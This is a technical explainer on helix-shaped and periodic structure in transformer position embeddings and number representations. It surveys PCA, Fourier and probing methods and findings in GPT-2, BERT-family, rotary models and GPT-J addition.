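# Helices in transformer position embeddings and number representations

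## Embeddings, principal components and what counts as a helix

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text. Some of these vectors have a natural order, such as those for successive positions in a text or for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. When researchers project such an ordered set into three dimensions and plot it, the points often trace a helix, the shape of a corkscrew, or a curve that bends and ripples somewhat like one. Some researchers propose that models add numbers by rotating these helices, much as one turns the hand of a clock.

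*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the circles for days and months and the spiral for numbers among the counterexamples to the view that a network stores every feature as a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a circle still lies in a plane, so it is evidence against the view that all features are one-dimensional, but not against linearity in the broader sense.

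### How tokens and positions become vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a trained table. This lookup ignores word order, so GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a second trained table for position, called the learned positional embedding. The table has 1,024 rows, one for each position the model can handle, and in the smallest version of GPT-2 each row holds 768 numbers. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) uses the prompt "Hello my name is Adam" as an example. A start marker takes position 0, which puts "name" at position 3, so the model adds row 3 of the position table to the token vector for "name".

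The sum starts off the residual stream, the running vector at each token to which every layer adds its output. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write this as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l,$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_i^l$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately.

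Many newer models have no position table. They use rotary position embeddings, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes as the most common strategy for the main types of attention. To set how strongly one token draws on another, an attention layer computes a query vector at the later token and a key vector at the earlier one, then takes their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up). The rotary scheme splits query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $M_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then, as *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) sets out,

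$$(M_m q)^{\top}(M_n k) = q^{\top} M_{n-m}\, k.$$

The relative rotation depends only on the distance between the two positions, so positions 12 and 9 give the same relative turn as positions 103 and 100. This rotation is part of the model's design and happens inside attention, so there is no row for "position 12" to plot. This confuses people. One reader of Yedidia's post offered plots of the positional embeddings of Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M, then conceded that neither model has such a table.

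Numbers have no separate embedding table either. A short integer is a token like any other; the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, for example, gives each integer from 0 to 999 a single token. "The vector for 37" can therefore mean its row in the token table or the residual stream at that token after some layer, and the two can look quite different.

### Principal components, similarity and frequency

Nobody can look at 768 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from a set of vectors and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to that one, and so on. Suppose a model stored the four seasons as follows (the numbers are invented), with the dot products between them alongside:

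| | Vector | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Spring | (0, 2, −1) | −1 | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| Summer | (−2, 0, 1) | −3 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Autumn | (0, −2, −1) | −1 | −3 | −1 | 5 |

The vectors average to zero, and their variances along the three axes are 2, 2 and 1. The axes are uncorrelated, so they are already the principal components, and they account for 40, 40 and 20 percent of the variance. A plot of the first two components puts the seasons in order around a circle. The third is positive for winter and summer and negative for spring and autumn. In a real model, these directions would not line up with the coordinate axes and there would be hundreds of others, but PCA would still recover them. However, PCA ranks directions by variance, and a direction with little variance may still be very important to the model's computation.

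The table of dot products is called the Gram matrix. If the vectors have mean zero, this matrix determines the PCA plot, apart from rotations and mirror images. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* to derive whole curves from a matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per item, that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. An item's coordinate on a component is its entry in the unit-length eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. For the seasons, (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8. Scaling it to unit length and multiplying by √8 recovers the coordinates 2, 0, −2, 0.

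Each row of this Gram matrix is the row above shifted by one step. The similarity between two seasons depends only on how far apart they are: 5 at distance zero, −1 at distance one, −3 at distance two. These values are the autocorrelation. A sequence whose similarities depend only on distance has translation symmetry. If it also wraps around, sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors of its Gram matrix. These components usually come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same period and variance, a quarter cycle apart. The top two components of the seasons are such a pair.

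The discrete Fourier transform looks for periods directly. For $N$ items with vectors $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_{N-1}$, it amounts to two sums for each frequency $\nu$,

$$C_\nu = \sum_n v_n \cos(2\pi\nu n), \qquad S_\nu = \sum_n v_n \sin(2\pi\nu n),$$

which multiply the sequence by a cosine wave and by a sine wave of that frequency and add up the results. Variation at that frequency accumulates and the rest cancels. The squared lengths of $C_\nu$ and $S_\nu$, added together and divided by $N$, give the power at period $T = 1/\nu$, and a Fourier spike is a peak in power relative to neighbouring frequencies. The seasons have power 8 at frequency 1/4, 8 again at its mirror image 3/4, and 4 at frequency 1/2, the same three numbers as the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. With real data the two methods part company, because PCA sorts by variance and the Fourier transform sorts by period. A faint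 but regular alternation between even and odd numbers can sit in the fortieth principal component and still stand out as a spike at period 2.

### Five curves and two meanings of "helix"

In the formulas below, $n$ or $a$ is the item's place in the sequence, and $x$ or $t$ is that place on a continuous scale.

| Curve | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Circle | $r\cos(2\pi n/T),\ r\sin(2\pi n/T)$ |
| Helix | $r\cos(2\pi n/T),\ r\sin(2\pi n/T),\ cn$ |
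| Generalized helix | a linear map of $a,\ \cos(2\pi a/T_1),\ \sin(2\pi a/T_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(2\pi a/T_k),\ \sin(2\pi a/T_k)$ |
| Lissajous curve | $A\sin(at),\ B\sin(bt+\delta)$, where $a$ and $b$ are here two different frequencies |
| Rippled curve, closed | $a_1\cos k_1x,\ a_1\sin k_1x,\ a_2\cos k_2x,\ a_2\sin k_2x,\ \dots$ |
| Rippled curve, open | $a_1\sin k_1x,\ a_2\cos k_2x,\ a_3\sin k_3x,\ \dots$ |

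In a rippled curve the frequencies $k_1, k_2, \dots$ rise and the amplitudes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ fall, so the curve has large, slow bends with smaller, faster ripples. The closed version suits values that wrap around, such as months, and the open version suits years or positions in a text. A helix needs two coordinates with the same frequency, but every coordinate of the open rippled curve has a different frequency. Plotting any two of its components against each other therefore gives a Lissajous curve. If one frequency is twice the other, this can be a U or a figure of eight, depending on the phase.

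Researchers use "helix" in two ways. One describes how a plot looks. Yedidia ran PCA on GPT-2's position embeddings and saw a helix when plotting the top three components, which hold about 90 percent of the variance in the smallest model. This use of the word doesn't involve choosing a period, and the turns aren't guaranteed to be equal.

Kantamneni and Tegmark define the helix as a formula and fit it to the data. They choose periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, reduce the residual stream for each number to 100 dimensions, and use linear regression to find the matrix that best maps the generalized helix onto those vectors. The formula describes an ordinary helix when it has only one period, but with four periods and the linear term it has nine basis functions, too many for one plot. The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from spikes in the Fourier spectrum of the language model GPT-J. They were more cautious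 about low frequencies, and included 100 partly because its magnitude was large and partly because people write numbers in base ten. A component with period 100 makes exactly one turn over the numbers 0 to 99, and smoothness (neighbouring items having similar vectors) can produce roughly the same pattern even if base ten plays no role.

Vectors can form a helix in one sense but not the other. The fitted formula can capture a period-2 component that is far too weak to appear in a plot of the top three principal components. A rippled curve can also look like a helix in those three components. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track the number of characters in a line resemble a helix in components 1 to 3 and a more complex twist in components 4 to 6.

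### Reading a vector and changing it

PCA and the Fourier transform describe where the vectors lie. To find out what information they hold, researchers train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that takes the model's vector $h$ and predicts some property $y$:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b).$$

For numbers, the property a probe predicts is often the residue class, the remainder after division by $T$. With $T = 10$, the probe predicts the last digit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the standard caution that high accuracy shows the information can be decoded, but not that the model relies on it. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, since the probe may be too weak. A good linear fit also doesn't reveal the shape of the data. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count with a linear regression ($R^2 = 0.985$), even though the representations of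 the counts lie along a twisting curve in about six dimensions.

Activation patching tests how a model uses a vector. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace some of its activations with the saved ones, and measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this layer by layer locates the parts of the model that process the landmark.

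Patching from a working prompt into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching in the other direction shows which are necessary for it. If an answer depends on activations A and B together, restoring A alone does nothing but corrupting A alone breaks the answer, so an experimenter who ran only the restoring version would wrongly dismiss A. Any result also holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

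Kantamneni and Tegmark adapt the method to curves. They corrupt the first number in an addition problem, then insert the point for the original number on their fitted helix instead of that number's true vector. They measure how much the correct answer's score rises. If the fitted point restores the answer about as well as the true vector does, the fit has kept most of the information the later layers use to produce the answer.

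### Four questions about any helix

These methods answer different questions:

1. Is the curve there?
2. Does it have a period that smoothness alone would not produce?
3. Does it make information separable, so that a linear probe can read it?
4. Does the model compute with it?

Claiming that a curve exists at all takes some care, because researchers always fit it to a finite set of points. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a ring through the seven weekday vectors of Llama-3.1-8B and moved an early-layer activation around it at constant speed. The model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each weekday and quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

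Vectors can lie on a curve without being periodic. For example, twenty points along a gentle arc lie on a curve, but the arc never repeats. To rule out smoothness as the explanation for an apparent period, a researcher has to show that the real vectors differ from a null model, which is artificial data that is equally smooth but has no built-in period.

Number vectors can also have a strong period without letting a classifier read the remainder. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, prove that a linear probe cannot beat chance at reading a number's remainder modulo $T$ if the vectors have no power at period $T$ or its harmonics, and that any amount of such power may still not be enough. In a simple case of their construction, suppose each number from 0 to 99 is represented by the sum of its two digits. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, so the spectrum has a spike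 at period 10, with at least eighty times the power of the frequencies on either side. But 19, 28, 37 and every other number whose digits add up to ten get the same value. There are only 19 possible sums, and no two numbers with the same sum share a last digit, so no classifier can get the last digit right for more than 19 of the hundred numbers, compared with 10 for blind guessing. Fu and colleagues also found a trained LSTM (an older, recurrent design) that had more power at period 10 than a comparable transformer but a probe accuracy no better than chance.

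Probes can recover information that a model doesn't use for a given task, as research on months illustrates. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The vectors for the months lie on a circle, and probes recover that circle on the month's token across the layers. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and only later converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum (or, oddly, the sum plus 100) in over 60 percent of cases, and never gave a month.

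Engels and colleagues had concluded from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that models do use these circles for calendar arithmetic. The two findings may be compatible, because moving the month's vector around its circle changes which month goes into the sum, and so changes the answer, whether or not the model adds by rotation.

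## Helices observed in learned positional embeddings

Learned position tables are an old design, but they make position easy to study because a researcher can read every position vector directly from the trained weights, without running the model on any text. This is a major reason that reports of a position helix mostly concern GPT-2 and other models of its generation.

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, made an early comparison of the learned position embeddings of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa with the fixed code of the original 2017 transformer, which gives each position a set of sines and cosines with preset periods. BERT and RoBERTa are models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides. For every pair of positions, Wang and Chen computed the cosine similarity, the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one. In GPT-2 and the fixed code, similarity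 rose and fell regularly with distance. In BERT, it was high for close neighbours and followed no clear pattern beyond that, except for a break at position 128. BERT's developers first trained it on sequences of 128 tokens and only later on 512, so the break falls where the second stage's new positions begin.

They also fitted a linear regression to predict the position number from the vector, using the first 512 positions of each table. On positions left out of the fit, the predictions were off by an average of 1.03 positions for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT. So a linear probe can read position from GPT-2's table, but this test doesn't distinguish vectors on a helix from vectors on a straight line.

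Wang and Chen attribute the gap to the training task. They argue that a model trained to fill in a missing word from the text on both sides can rely on nearby words, while a model trained to predict the next token needs more precise position information. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and other training choices clearly matter. When they trained a simplified RoBERTa with smaller batches, the similarities between its position embeddings looked much like BERT's, except that they lacked the break at position 128.

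### The curve in GPT-2

Yedidia's 2023 post, *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, covers OpenAI's four sizes of GPT-2 and five versions that a Stanford group trained. Eight of the nine models show a clear helix. The curve for GPT-2 XL, the largest, only slightly resembles one, and Yedidia had no explanation for this.

The Stanford curves are shakier than OpenAI's and have more loops, and three components capture less of their variance. The only training difference Yedidia knew of was that Stanford used the public OpenWebText dataset, while OpenAI used a private one. Whatever the cause, the GPT-2 design alone doesn't determine the number of loops, which is some evidence against the idea that the model needs one particular period to track position.

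In the OpenAI models, the early end of the helix also looks frayed. When Yedidia reran PCA on only positions 100 to 1,023, the fraying disappeared and the top three components held substantially more of the variance, so the first hundred vectors must partly use other directions. Excluding those vectors made very little difference for the Stanford models. PCA on only the first 100 positions showed that the OpenAI models space these points far apart, perhaps because telling position 3 from position 4 matters more than telling 703 from 704. Yedidia couldn't interpret the shape of the Stanford plots for this range. PCA picks three new directions for each subset, so these plots aren't close-ups of the first one.

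The lengths of the vectors change at about the same place. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, measured them in the small, medium and large models and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. Gibson suggests a reason. GPT-2 rescales the vector at each token before attention reads it, dividing by a quantity proportional to the vector's length. Token and position vectors are nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15, so for token $t$ at position $i$ that length is roughly

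$$|W_E[t] + W_{pos}[i]| \approx \sqrt{|W_E[t]|^2 + |W_{pos}[i]|^2},$$

where $W_E[t]$ is the token's vector and $W_{pos}[i]$ the position's. If all position vectors have the same length, the second term is a constant, and the rescaling shrinks a given token by the same factor wherever it stands. The argument gives training a reason to keep the lengths equal, although nobody has shown that this is why they are equal.

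GPT-2's position embeddings have constant length, so they lie on a sphere centered at the origin. An exact helix can't stay on a sphere, because it moves steadily along its axis and eventually gets arbitrarily far from the origin. So the whole GPT-2 curve can only approximate a helix.

Another problem with the name "helix" is that the leading singular vectors of GPT-2's table look like sine waves of different frequencies along the position axis, which is closer to the open rippled curve than to a helix. (Singular vectors are what PCA would find without subtracting the mean.) Many individual entries of the embedding vectors also roughly trace a sine wave or a slightly more angular triangle wave as position changes, and plotting one entry against another gives shapes that resemble Lissajous figures.

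Yedidia mentions two earlier observations, a Reddit post about the sine-like entries and Lukas Finnveden's finding that the similarity between rows is periodic, and says the helix explains both. A rippled curve would also explain them. The two shapes are hard to tell apart by eye with only a few loops across 1,024 positions. The large share of variance in three components doesn't settle the question either, since a random walk can also have most of its variance in three components.

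### Where position sits among the 768 numbers

The strongest singular directions of GPT-2's position embedding table concentrate on perhaps 40 of the 768 entries, and the other entries stay close to zero at every position. The shape of the PCA curve doesn't show this, because PCA gives the same picture however the coordinates are rotated. *positional encoding visualization* (2022) describes this sparseness in both BERT and GPT-2, and suggests that it leaves the remaining entries free for information about the token, which is richer and needs more room.

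Yedidia plotted token vectors in the three main position directions and found little spread there. Adding a token vector to a position vector therefore works almost like concatenating them, and later layers can recover either one. A model could get the same separation by storing position as an arc or a zigzag instead of a helix, as long as it kept position in its own subspace.

The curve can also be described without waves or periods. *understanding positional features in layer 0 saes*, a research note from 2024, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few items in a large dictionary of directions. Applied to the sum of token and position vectors in GPT-2 small, with a limit of 128 positions, the autoencoder found only about 50 positional features in a dictionary of 24,576. Each feature is active over a short range of positions, and these ranges overlap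 to cover the whole curve. There are fewer features than positions because adjacent positions have very similar vectors, and the training method penalises near-duplicates.

### The first and last positions

Yedidia left position 0 out of every plot because it was always an outlier, and found that position 1,023 also lay off the curve. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes a helix with outliers at the first and last positions in a much smaller model, which has two attention layers and no MLPs. The last position falls almost exactly at the centre of the plot of components 1 and 2. The first position has small negative dot products with its neighbours, while other pairs of nearby positions have large positive ones.

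The post guesses that the last position's vector may matter less because no later token has to attend to it. Training would then push it less strongly toward the curve.

Position 0 of GPT-2 seems to function differently from the other positions. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studies the tendency of tokens to put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Each query includes a query bias, which is the same for all tokens. Across the attention heads of layers 4 to 11, the key that comes from the first position's vector points in nearly the same direction as this bias, while the keys from all other positions point somewhat away from it. Every later token therefore gives the first position a high attention score, regardless of the later token's content. If the first position's vector lay close to its neighbours on a smooth curve, the neighbours would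 very likely draw attention as well.

The outliers in BERT-like models have a simpler explanation. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, found that positions 0 and 511 fall off the circle in ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. During training, these positions always hold the same special tokens, which open and close the sequence. Because the model only sees the sum of token and position vectors, adding any vector to the position vector and subtracting it from the special token's vector changes nothing. The two position vectors are therefore largely arbitrary, and there's no reason to expect them to lie on the circle.

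### Other models with a position table

Wennberg and Henter ran PCA on twelve position-embedding tables, eight from ALBERT and four from BERT. Position vectors vary along far fewer dimensions than word vectors. In the uncased base version of BERT, eight components hold half the variance of the position table, while the word table needs 185. The first three components hold only 23 to 28 percent of the position variance in the BERT models and 27 to 50 percent in the ALBERT models, so a three-dimensional plot of BERT's position table would omit most of its variance. In GPT-2 small, three components hold about 90 percent, which is unusually high by comparison.

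The leading components of ALBERT's position embeddings are smooth oscillations that come in approximate sine-cosine pairs. In the base model (version 2), the strongest frequencies correspond to 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions, or periods of roughly 512, 102, 34 and 10 positions. The first two components trace almost one full circle over the positions, and other pairs go around several times. In terms of the generalized helix, the embeddings have sine-cosine pairs but no obvious linear term. The pairing is consistent with the near translation symmetry of the Gram matrix, which can be reconstructed from a handful of components.

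Wennberg and Henter also note that the ALBERT models often use about ten components and that 512 is 2 to the ninth power, and they suggest that the components may work somewhat like binary digits. The frequencies they report fit this badly, because they increase by factors of five, three and a little over three, whereas binary digits would double in frequency from one to the next. The components might resemble digits in a larger base, but four frequencies from one model are weak evidence for any base. Smoothness alone may explain the single turn over the whole range, but the faster turns need to be compared with a null model.

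RoBERTa is a less clear case. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023), in *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*, report sinusoid-like components in position embeddings learned through masked-word training. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the model was RoBERTa, whose position similarities had looked non-periodic to Wang and Chen. Both results can be right. A similarity score sums all the components, so waves of several frequencies can cancel at long distances even though each is plainly visible on its own.

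In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) made the broadest comparison of next-token predictors. They averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of positions at each distance. Their models varied in size and included the Galactica family, trained on academic papers; the OPT family, trained on general text; and CodeParrot, a GPT-2 design trained on Python code.

| Model | How similarity changes with distance |
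|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Strong, regular oscillation |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | Oscillation |
| Galactica 6.7B | Close to a steady decline |
| OPT 350M | Oscillation much like GPT-2's |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | No periodic structure |
| CodeParrot 110M | Oscillation, but different from that of GPT-2 at a similar size |
| CodeParrot 1.5B | Unlike both the small CodeParrot and GPT-2 of the same size |
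| GPT-2 124M, trained on neuroscience articles | Weak decline over about 450 positions to below zero, then back to zero |

Nearly all of these models learn similar vectors for nearby positions, but fewer show oscillation. Size alone doesn't explain which ones do, because the OPT model that oscillates is larger than one that doesn't and smaller than several others that don't. Luo and Love found that the peaks and troughs fall at different distances across model sizes and designs. This suggests that the waves don't follow a unit of text, such as a typical sentence or paragraph, since the peaks should then fall at the same distances in models trained on similar text. Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillation is useful, perhaps for telling distant positions apart, or an accident of training.

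GPT-2 XL belongs to the oscillating group here, although its plot is the one that barely looks like a helix. This is possible because the similarity score uses all the dimensions, while the plot shows only three. Periodic similarity and a visible helix are therefore separate observations, and each needs its own evidence.

The last row of the table covers three training runs, on articles with their tokens in forward, backward or permuted order. All three produced this weak decline, and none produced the strong waves of OpenAI's model of the same size. The standard GPT-2 design can evidently learn a position table without strong waves.

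Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained a positional embedding table from scratch and tracked its changes. The model had 89 million parameters, 512 numbers per vector and 256 positions, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After two passes through the data, neighbouring positions had clearly correlated values, but the individual entries were still much rougher than sine waves, with any drift or rhythm hard to see by eye. The training run was short, so the table may not have settled, but the result suggests that similarity between neighbours can appear well before any clean wave does.

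### A helix from a code that was sinusoidal by design

In a learned table, training produces the sine-like waves. In *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, Lu and Guo (2023) instead studied a small Portuguese-to-English translation model that used the original transformer's fixed position encoding. The encoding's vectors have 128 entries, or 64 sine-cosine pairs, with periods from about 6 tokens to about 60,000.

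Every pair in this code traces a circle by construction, yet PCA on the first 80 positions produces an arch rather than a circle or a helix. Lu and Guo compare it to the Gateway Arch in St. Louis. The formula for the pairs' periods shows that 46 of the 64 pairs don't complete one turn within 80 positions. These pairs drift slowly and mostly together. Because PCA picks out shared variation, the slow drift takes up the top two components, and the fast circles appear in lower-ranked ones.

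Lu and Guo ran 1,000 random sentences through the encoder, the half of the model that reads the Portuguese, and averaged the output vectors at each position. The helix appeared in these averages, which had nearly all their variance in three components, whereas the variance of the original position code was spread over many. In the decoder, which writes the English, the second attention layer contained another helix, and the final output returned to an arch.

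A helix appeared in learned embeddings that nobody had designed to contain one, while none was visible in a code made entirely of circles. Neither the presence nor the absence of a helix in a plot of the top components is therefore a reliable sign of whether a code has periodic parts. The helix may also reflect some grammar as well as position, because sentences tend to open with certain kinds of words and close with others, and averaging over any number of sentences doesn't remove these regularities. Lu and Guo's assumption that averaging removes everything except position, because different sentences have unrelated content, is too strong.

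### Models without a position table

In GPT-2 the pattern persists into the middle layers. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) fed the model 128 passages of 1,024 tokens from old books, then averaged the residual stream over passages and middle layers so that mainly position remained. They plotted every pair of the top six components, and all fifteen plots showed a clear, orderly curve. This agrees with other measurements inside GPT-2, in which the positional part of the vectors has about a dozen dimensions and is nearly orthogonal to the part that depends on context.

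The same analysis found no helix in LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with rotary embeddings, even though the model rotates its queries and keys at every layer. With 64 passages of 2,048 tokens, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. The tail is visible only in pairings that include one of the first few components, and the rest show a shapeless cloud. Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tail comes from the rotations, from the way attention outputs converge as the number of earlier tokens grows, or from both.

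The second cause could be enough by itself. Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over all tokens so far, and every passage begins with the same start marker, as it did here. The marker then gets a tenth of the weight at the tenth token and a thousandth at the thousandth. Averaged over many passages, the head's output moves quickly away from the marker's vector at first and then hardly moves, which would look like a tail running into a cloud. *Positional Information Can Emerge Through Causal Attention Making Nearby Token Embeddings Similar* (Zuo et al., 2024) reports a related result for models with no position code. If each token can attend only to earlier ones, nearby tokens can end up with more similar vectors than distant ones, even in a network with random, untrained weights.

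*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes a cleaner measurement in Pythia, a family of rotary models, by keeping content from varying with position. It feeds each model 32 sequences, each made up of a start marker and 127 random tokens, and averages the middle-layer vectors at each position. These averages substitute for the position embedding table that rotary models lack. The Pythia models carry position in the residual stream, and the same method works from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It would also allow a fairer search for a helix than the LLaMA plots, because random tokens have no openings or endings that could affect the average.

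## Helices fitted to the representations of integers

Rotary models have no table of position embeddings, but every language model has vectors for numbers, so researchers can look for number helices in both current and older models. The search began with spikes in a Fourier spectrum rather than a plot.

### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition problems such as "Put together 15 and 93". Neither number exceeded 260, which kept every answer within 520, the limit for single-token numbers in GPT-2's tokenizer. After fine-tuning, the model answered 99.74 percent of unseen problems correctly.

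The Fourier transform of the model's token vectors for 0 to 520 had peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models had similar peaks. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in the outputs of the later layers by converting each layer's output into a score for every possible answer. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and attention in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and by 10. Other outputs raised the scores of all numbers near 108.

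Zhou and colleagues proposed that slow waves narrow the answer down to a range of numbers and fast waves pick out a number within that range. A wave with period 520 has one broad peak, which the model can place near 108 but has difficulty placing exactly there. A wave with period 2 has a peak at every even number, so the model only has to select one of two settings.

They tested this by filtering. They changed each layer's output as little as possible, subject to the condition that its scores for the answers contained no slow waves, or no fast ones. The dividing line was a period of about 10.4. Accuracy fell as follows from 99.74 percent:

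| Filtered part | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The kinds of error also fit the proposal. With slow waves filtered out of the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. With fast waves filtered out of attention, they were off by less than 6. This is good evidence that the model uses fast periodic components but weak evidence for slow ones, because the filter doesn't distinguish a general representation of size from a real period of 20, 50 or 100.

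GPT-2 XL trained from scratch on the addition problems alone reached 94.44 percent accuracy but developed no spikes, so the periods come from pretraining on text. They also don't depend on fine-tuning for addition, since GPT-J and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, showed similar spectra when Zhou and colleagues gave them four worked examples in the prompt. 93 percent of GPT-J's wrong answers and 73 percent of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10.

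### From a spectrum to a formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the integers from 0 to 360 through an unmodified GPT-J and collected the residual stream after the first layer. They used this rather than the raw token vectors because earlier work had found that the first layer does important processing of numbers. The averaged Fourier spectrum of the residual stream had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni writes in a blog post on the paper that it also had "many low frequency components".

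The period-2 peak appears in a transform of 360 vectors but disappears with 361, which Kantamneni and Tegmark count as a limitation. This is partly because a transform of 360 vectors has a component at exactly period 2, while a transform of 361 has components only near it. A pure alternation between even and odd would keep about 64 percent of its height at the closest of these, so the peak should shrink but not vanish, and it was probably modest to begin with. Kantamneni and Tegmark's case for keeping period 2 rests more on later experiments, in which it affected the model's answers.

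Kantamneni and Tegmark's PCA suggests that GPT-J's number representations also have a linear component. Over 0 to 360, the first principal component jumps sharply at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones. They therefore restricted the rest of the work to 0 to 99, where the first component is close to a straight line. The distance between two number vectors also keeps growing as the numbers move apart, though less than proportionally. This wouldn't happen in a code with only the periods 2, 5 and 10, because it would repeat every ten numbers.

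They combined the line and the waves in one formula:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right].$$

Here $h_a$ is the model's vector for the number $a$. The list $B(a)$ is the same for every model and every layer. The matrix $C$ holds everything specific to the model. It has one column for each entry of $B(a)$, and each column is a direction in the model's vector space.

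For the number 37, the linear entry is 37. Dividing 37 by each period gives a number of turns, and the other entries are the cosines and sines of the angles that remain after dropping the whole turns.

| Period | Turns | Remaining angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 133.2° | −0.685 | 0.729 |

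This gives

$$B(37) = [37,\ -1,\ 0,\ -0.809,\ 0.588,\ -0.309,\ -0.951,\ -0.685,\ 0.729].$$

The numbers 37 and 47 share six of their nine entries, those with periods 2, 5 and 10. For 47, the linear entry changes to 47 and the last pair to −0.982 and 0.187. But 37 and 38 share only three entries.

The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the formula's nine functions can contribute to the fit. The period-2 "circle" is just two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the period-2 sine has negligible magnitude in their fit, but any model would give that result, so it isn't evidence about GPT-J.

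### Fitting the helix, and what the plots can show

To find $C$, they used PCA to reduce the vectors at the first number's token in prompts of the form $a+b$ to 100 dimensions, then ran their regression on the results. GPT-J processes tokens from left to right, so the vector at $a$ can't depend on $b$. There are so only a hundred different vectors, and 100 dimensions are enough to hold all their variation. They then undid the PCA step to express $C$ in the model's full 4,096 dimensions. They repeated this at each layer with every combination of one to four periods.

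The plots use the pseudoinverse of $C$ to turn a model vector back into estimates of the nine entries. Plotting the estimated sine against the estimated cosine for one period should give a circle. In GPT-J it does, and numbers with the same remainder when divided by the period are grouped together.

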